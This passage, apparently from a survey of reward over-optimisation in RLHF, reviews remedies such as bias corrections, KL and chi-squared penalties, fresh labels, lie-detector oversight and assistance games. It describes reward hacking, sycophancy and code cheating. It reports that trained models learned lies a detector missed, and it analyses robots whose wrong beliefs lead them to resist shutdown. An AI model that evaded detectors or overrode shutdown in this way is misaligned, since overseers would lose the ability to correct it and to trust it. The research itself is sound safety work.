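The same correction helps the first assistant but ruins the second. Any test that only scores a fixed set of replies gives the same result for both, because the reward models and the test replies are the same. Lamparth and colleagues prove in general that no such test can distinguish between a clean success, a success that also strengthens another bias, a harmful substitution, and a correction that goes too far. This holds even if the testers know the true reward of every reply.

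They also prove that developers who measure true quality and every other feature that might change can distinguish these outcomes by examining the replies of policies trained with the original and corrected rewards. They recommend testing a correction on at least two different starting policies and tracking at least length, confidence and sycophancy. Such a test can still miss a shift towards an unmeasured feature.

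The theorem shows that substitution can happen, but not how often it does. Lamparth and colleagues demonstrated it from start to finish with only one assistant and one reward model. They also retested two published corrections on five reward models. One correction reduced the average correlation between length and score from 0.316 to 0.037 across all the replies in a test set. Among replies to the same question, however, four of the five models then favoured shorter replies, and in three of them this bias was stronger than the original length bias in either direction. Using the corrected models to choose the best of several drafts gave worse results than before in some cases and better results in others. These failures may be overcorrections rather than substitutions, since the researchers did not measure which other features changed.

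Other experiments also gave mixed results. Li and colleagues trained two assistants with a small length penalty. One lost 8 points on school mathematics and 7 on a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, whereas multiple-choice accuracy had not changed in Lamparth and colleagues' experiment. The other gained 2 points on mathematics and stayed the same on the multiple-choice test. The harm from a length penalty therefore depends on the model, the reward and the strength of the penalty.

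Some corrections reduce several biases at once. When Beigi and colleagues trained an Auditor only on sycophancy, average reply length fell from 347 to 178 tokens and the rate of cheating on code fell from 61% to 48%. This does not contradict the theorem, because an Auditor lowers the reward of any reply that looks like an exploit, whereas a length penalty changes the reward for only one feature.

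Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 published works on correcting reward biases and found that none reported enough evidence to rule out substitution. Twelve showed that the resulting policy had improved but did not report enough about its other features. Their tests might have missed substitution, but we can't conclude that their corrections caused it.

### Stopping early or staying close to the start

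Developers can limit over-optimisation by stopping training early. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, this had much the same effect as a KL penalty. To know when to stop, developers need an independent measure of quality, such as fresh human ratings. Lamparth and colleagues mention a method by Karwowski and colleagues (2024) that uses a bound on the reward's error to decide when to stop, but such a bound may be hard to establish for human preferences.

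A stronger KL penalty prevents useful changes as well as harmful ones. In Beigi and colleagues' experiment, it cut sycophancy by 14 points and helpfulness by 9. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) proposes penalising changes in how often the system visits each state and takes each action there, instead of changes in its choices alone. For example, a car that steers slightly further left at every moment makes almost the same choices as before but soon leaves the road. A penalty on changes in visited states would count the time it spends off the road.

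They measure the change with the chi-squared divergence,

$$\chi^2 = \sum_{s,a} \frac{\big(\mu_\pi(s,a) - \mu_{\text{ref}}(s,a)\big)^2}{\mu_{\text{ref}}(s,a)},$$

where $\mu_\pi(s,a)$ and $\mu_{\text{ref}}(s,a)$ are the shares of time, with later steps discounted, that the new and starting policies spend taking action $a$ in state $s$. Suppose the learned and true rewards have a positive correlation $r$ under the starting policy. If the learned reward rises by $G$ standard deviations, the true reward rises by at least

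$$\frac{G - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}}{r}$$

of its own standard deviations. This is because the learned reward consists of a part proportional to the true reward and an unrelated part, and the square root is the most that the unrelated part can contribute to $G$. With a correlation of 0.8 and a divergence of 1, a gain of 0.7 in the learned reward guarantees a gain of 0.125 in the true reward. A gain of 0.5 guarantees nothing, since all of it could come from the unrelated part.

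An assistant that gives a single reply has no later states to consider, but the choice of divergence still matters. In the earlier example of catastrophic Goodhart, the KL divergence shrank towards zero as the errors grew from 100 to 1,000,000. The chi-squared divergence for the same policies rises from about 10,000 to 100 million, so a chi-squared penalty would prevent those policies. It would also prevent an assistant from making a rare but excellent reply much more common.

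Laidlaw and colleagues report that their penalty prevented reward hacking better than the usual penalty in four realistic settings, including RLHF. Their guarantee depends on the starting policy. If the learned reward is already a poor guide to that policy's behaviour, staying close to that behaviour will not make the reward a better guide.

### Giving less weight to fragile scores

Ono and colleagues keep the KL penalty but reduce the influence of scores that a slight change to the reward model would overturn. In the kind of reinforcement learning they use, the assistant writes several replies to a question, and the reward model scores them. A reply's advantage is its score minus the group's average. Training makes replies with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely, so if the sign is wrong, training pushes the assistant in the wrong direction.

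The reward model's last step multiplies a vector $h$, which represents the reply, by a vector of weights. If $\bar h$ is the average of $h$ over the group and $A$ is a reply's advantage, the smallest change in the weights that could reverse its sign has length

$$\Delta = \frac{|A|}{\lVert h - \bar h \rVert}.$$

The method multiplies each advantage by $1 - \varepsilon/\Delta$, where ε is the size of the weight error to guard against. Suppose two replies both have an advantage of 0.2, but one is 1 unit from the group's average representation and the other is 4 units away. Dividing advantage by distance gives Δ values of 0.2 and 0.05. With ε = 0.1, the first reply's advantage falls to 0.1 and the second's falls to −0.2. Training then makes the second reply less likely, because its high score depends on the exact weights.

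Ono and colleagues compared the method with four others in six settings, using larger reward models or GPT-4.1 Nano in place of the true reward, and the method came first in five. For the 1-billion-parameter summariser, it raised the win rate from 21% to 60%, while the next best method reached 47%. With a different 1.5-billion-parameter model, its win rate was 66%, about the same as ordinary reinforcement learning and below the 78% achieved by a method that changes how the reward model is trained. Its advantage over ordinary training was largest when the reward model had little data, and it added almost no computing time.

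The method also did better than ideal early stopping, since its final true reward was higher than the peak reached by ordinary training. But neither method prevented collapse when the KL penalty was very weak, so the new weights do not replace the penalty. The researchers chose each method's settings using the true reward, which real developers could not do. The method also does not protect against a firmly established bias in the reward model. If all the evidence in the data favours flattery, a flattering reply's advantage may be large and hard to reverse.

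### Fresh labels during training

New judgements of the assistant's latest replies are meant to catch errors that the original data could not reveal. Suppose the starting policy gives a harmful reply once in 1,000 times and the reward model overrates it. A random sample of ten replies would miss it 99% of the time. If training makes the assistant give that reply half the time, ten new samples would miss it 0.1% of the time, so a few new labels can expose the mistake.

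New comparisons reduced over-optimisation in Wolf and colleagues' experiment but did not eliminate it. They do not help if raters fail to recognise the harmful reply, and a rater who believes a false claim will approve of it in every round. Feedback given after the consequences can correct some of these judgements if people find out what happened.

### Lie detectors for raters

Raters could also get help when an assistant's answers are hard to check. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2026) tested a method that trains a simple classifier to detect lies from a language model's internal activity. An expensive expert judges the replies that the classifier flags, a cheaper rater judges the rest, and the resulting comparisons are used for RLHF.

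Both raters were simulated. The cheap rater preferred an undetected lie to the truth 73% of the time, but a detected lie only 12% of the time. If the detector catches 99% of lies, lies win less than 13% of all comparisons. But the few undetected lies still win most of their comparisons, so a reward model that learns to recognise such lies may reward them.

With a detector that caught 99% of the lies in the training data, 34% of replies from a model with 1 billion parameters contained undetected lies, compared with 14% for one with 405 billion. The trend is encouraging, but if the detector had still missed only 1% of lies, at most 1% of replies would have contained undetected lies, even if every reply were a lie. Training had therefore probably favoured lies the detector missed, or the detector was less accurate on the assistant's own writing than on the training data.

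The method saves money only if the detector rarely flags honest replies, because an expert has to check each flagged reply. The detector therefore needs to train on data similar to the replies that raters will see. When it caught 90% of the lies in its training data, a detector trained on similar data flagged 1.9% of a Qwen model's honest replies, while one trained on a different dataset, MASK, flagged 67%. The difference was smaller for Llama, at 0.3% and 3.7%. Hollinsworth and colleagues also found that a detector for an 8-billion-parameter model could flag more than half of the model's own honest replies when the detector had trained on other models' text.

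A cheaper version rejects every flagged reply without asking an expert. It worked about as well when the detector rarely flagged honest replies, but otherwise it would teach the assistant to avoid many true answers. *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize* (Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues, 2026) found that in unfamiliar cases, trained detectors barely outperformed language models simply asked to identify lies. Detectors may therefore need training data that cover everything an assistant will say, which could be hard to collect.

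The detector must also catch most lies, and training must not change the assistant too much. *Avoiding AI Deception*, an account of earlier work by the research organisation FAR.AI, reports that models became honest when the detector caught a high share of lies, the KL penalty was strong, and the assistant trained on existing replies instead of its own new ones. Otherwise, they could learn to evade the detector. *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (2025) cautions that strong penalties may be impractical for the most advanced models, because developers are using weaker and weaker ones when they train models to reason. In Hollinsworth and colleagues' test data, each lie contradicted information in the prompt, so a monitor that read the text could have caught it more easily. The experiments therefore do not show how well the method would work on lies that only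 the model's internal activity reveals.

### Systems that stay uncertain about the reward

All these remedies still give the system a fixed reward to maximise. In *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016), Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues propose a game, called an assistance game, in which a person and a robot share a reward that only the person knows. The robot does best by learning what the person wants while it helps, and the person has a reason to teach. For example, a gardener might demonstrate how to prune several kinds of plant even if only one needs pruning today.

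*The Off-Switch Game* (2016), by the same researchers, shows why such a robot might let people switch it off. Suppose a robot can change a user's flight. It estimates a 60% chance that the change is worth 10 to the user and a 40% chance that it is worth −10. The robot can make the change at once, switch itself off, or propose the change and let the user decide whether to switch it off.

| Robot's choice | Expected value to the user |
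|---|---|
| Change the flight at once | 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 |
| Switch itself off | 0 |
| Let the user decide | 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6 |

Letting the user decide is best because the user will stop the change if it is bad. If $U$ is the value of the action and the user never makes mistakes, the general result is

$$\mathbb{E}[\max(U, 0)] \;\ge\; \max(\mathbb{E}[U], 0).$$

The left side is the value of waiting, and the right side is the value of the better of the other two choices. The two sides are equal only if the robot is sure that the action is not harmful or sure that it is not beneficial.

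The robot has less reason to wait if the user makes mistakes. If the user makes the wrong decision with probability $e$, waiting is worth $6 - 10e$, which is more than the 2 from acting at once only when $e$ is below 40%. The robot also has less reason to wait as it becomes more confident that the change is good. At 99% confidence, acting at once is worth 9.8 and waiting for a user who is wrong 5% of the time is worth 9.4, so the robot will act without asking.

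This is the right decision if the robot's beliefs are reasonable, but a wrong model can make the robot confident and harmful. Suppose its designers included price and journey time among the things the user might care about, but forgot that the user is travelling with a friend. The new flight is cheaper and faster, so it is an improvement under every reward the robot considers possible. If the user tries to switch the robot off, it can only conclude that the user has made a mistake.

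*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2018) constructs cases in which errors of this kind remove the robot's incentive to obey a shutdown command. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) also finds that a robot performs worse when it has the wrong model of what people care about or how rational they are. But Milli and colleagues prove that when people make mistakes, a robot with a correct model can always do better than one that simply follows orders. They therefore recommend that robots sometimes disobey but err on the side of obedience, and look for signs that their model is wrong.

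Defenders can also reply that designers should include a wider range of possible rewards. Suppose the robot allows a 1% chance that the new flight is harmful for some unknown reason. It believes that users press the switch 95% of the time when a change is harmful and 5% of the time when it is not. One press raises the probability of harm to 16%, and a second independent press raises it to 78%. If a harmless change is worth 10 and a harmful one −10, a robot that could override the switch would still go ahead after one press but stop after two. The wider range therefore makes the error correctable, though perhaps not soon enough. Carey suggests making shutdown depend on a small component that engineers can verify, so that it still works if the robot's beliefs about the reward are wrong.

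A robot that maximised a fixed reward with the same omission would be no safer, since it would never have a reason to ask. The main objection to relying on uncertainty is therefore that it does not guarantee obedience.

Uncertainty can also help when engineers write the reward themselves. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) treats a written reward as evidence about what its designer wanted in the situations the designer had in mind. In the paper's example, a designer tests a robot on maps with grass and dirt but no lava. The robot shouldn't conclude that lava is harmless, because any reward value for lava would have produced the same behaviour in the tests. If crossing lava would save 5 steps, each with a reward of −1, but might bring a reward of −100, a cautious robot goes round. It will also avoid unfamiliar ground that is safe, so designers have to balance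 safety against usefulness.

For years, researchers tested assistance games with only a few possible rewards, because planning under uncertainty takes a lot of computation. *AssistanceZero* (2025) uses an assistance game set in Minecraft, where an assistant helps a person build a structure without being told which of about $10^{400}$ possible structures is the goal. With a simulated person whose behaviour imitated real players, the assistant did about 27% of the building on structures it had not seen during training. It was more effective than an assistant trained with a carefully tuned standard method.

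The result shows that assistance games can work with a very large number of possible goals. But the goals all consisted of placing blocks, and these figures come from tests with a fixed model of the person. They do not show what would happen if the person wanted something the assistant could not represent, as in the flight example.

### Matching remedies to failures

The table also includes remedies from earlier experiments and proofs.

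| Condition that leads to failure | Design choice | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Reward models make different errors about unfamiliar replies | An ensemble with a penalty for disagreement | Errors that all the models share |
| A known superficial feature raises the score | A corrected reward model, with checks on the trained policy's other features | Features that nobody measures |
| The reward model has unknown weaknesses | An Auditor trained against a Hacker | Biases in the preference data |
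| Scores become unreliable as the policy changes | A KL penalty, less weight on fragile scores, and fresh labels | Errors that are stable or that raters do not notice |
| Small changes in actions lead to unfamiliar states | A penalty on changes in visited states | A poor starting policy or a weakly correlated reward |
| Raters cannot recognise false or harmful replies | Lie detectors trained on similar data, or feedback after the consequences | Undetected lies and consequences that people never discover |
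| Attackers corrupt the labels | Randomised labels to limit each label's influence | Many attacks still succeed |
| Raters gain by misreporting their preferences | Median-based aggregation, supported by a proof | Features that a policy cannot vary independently |
| The method misunderstands people's mistakes | A model of the particular bias | Biases that the designer did not include |
| The reward omits something people care about | Uncertainty about the reward, with a human able to intervene | Rewards that the system considers impossible |
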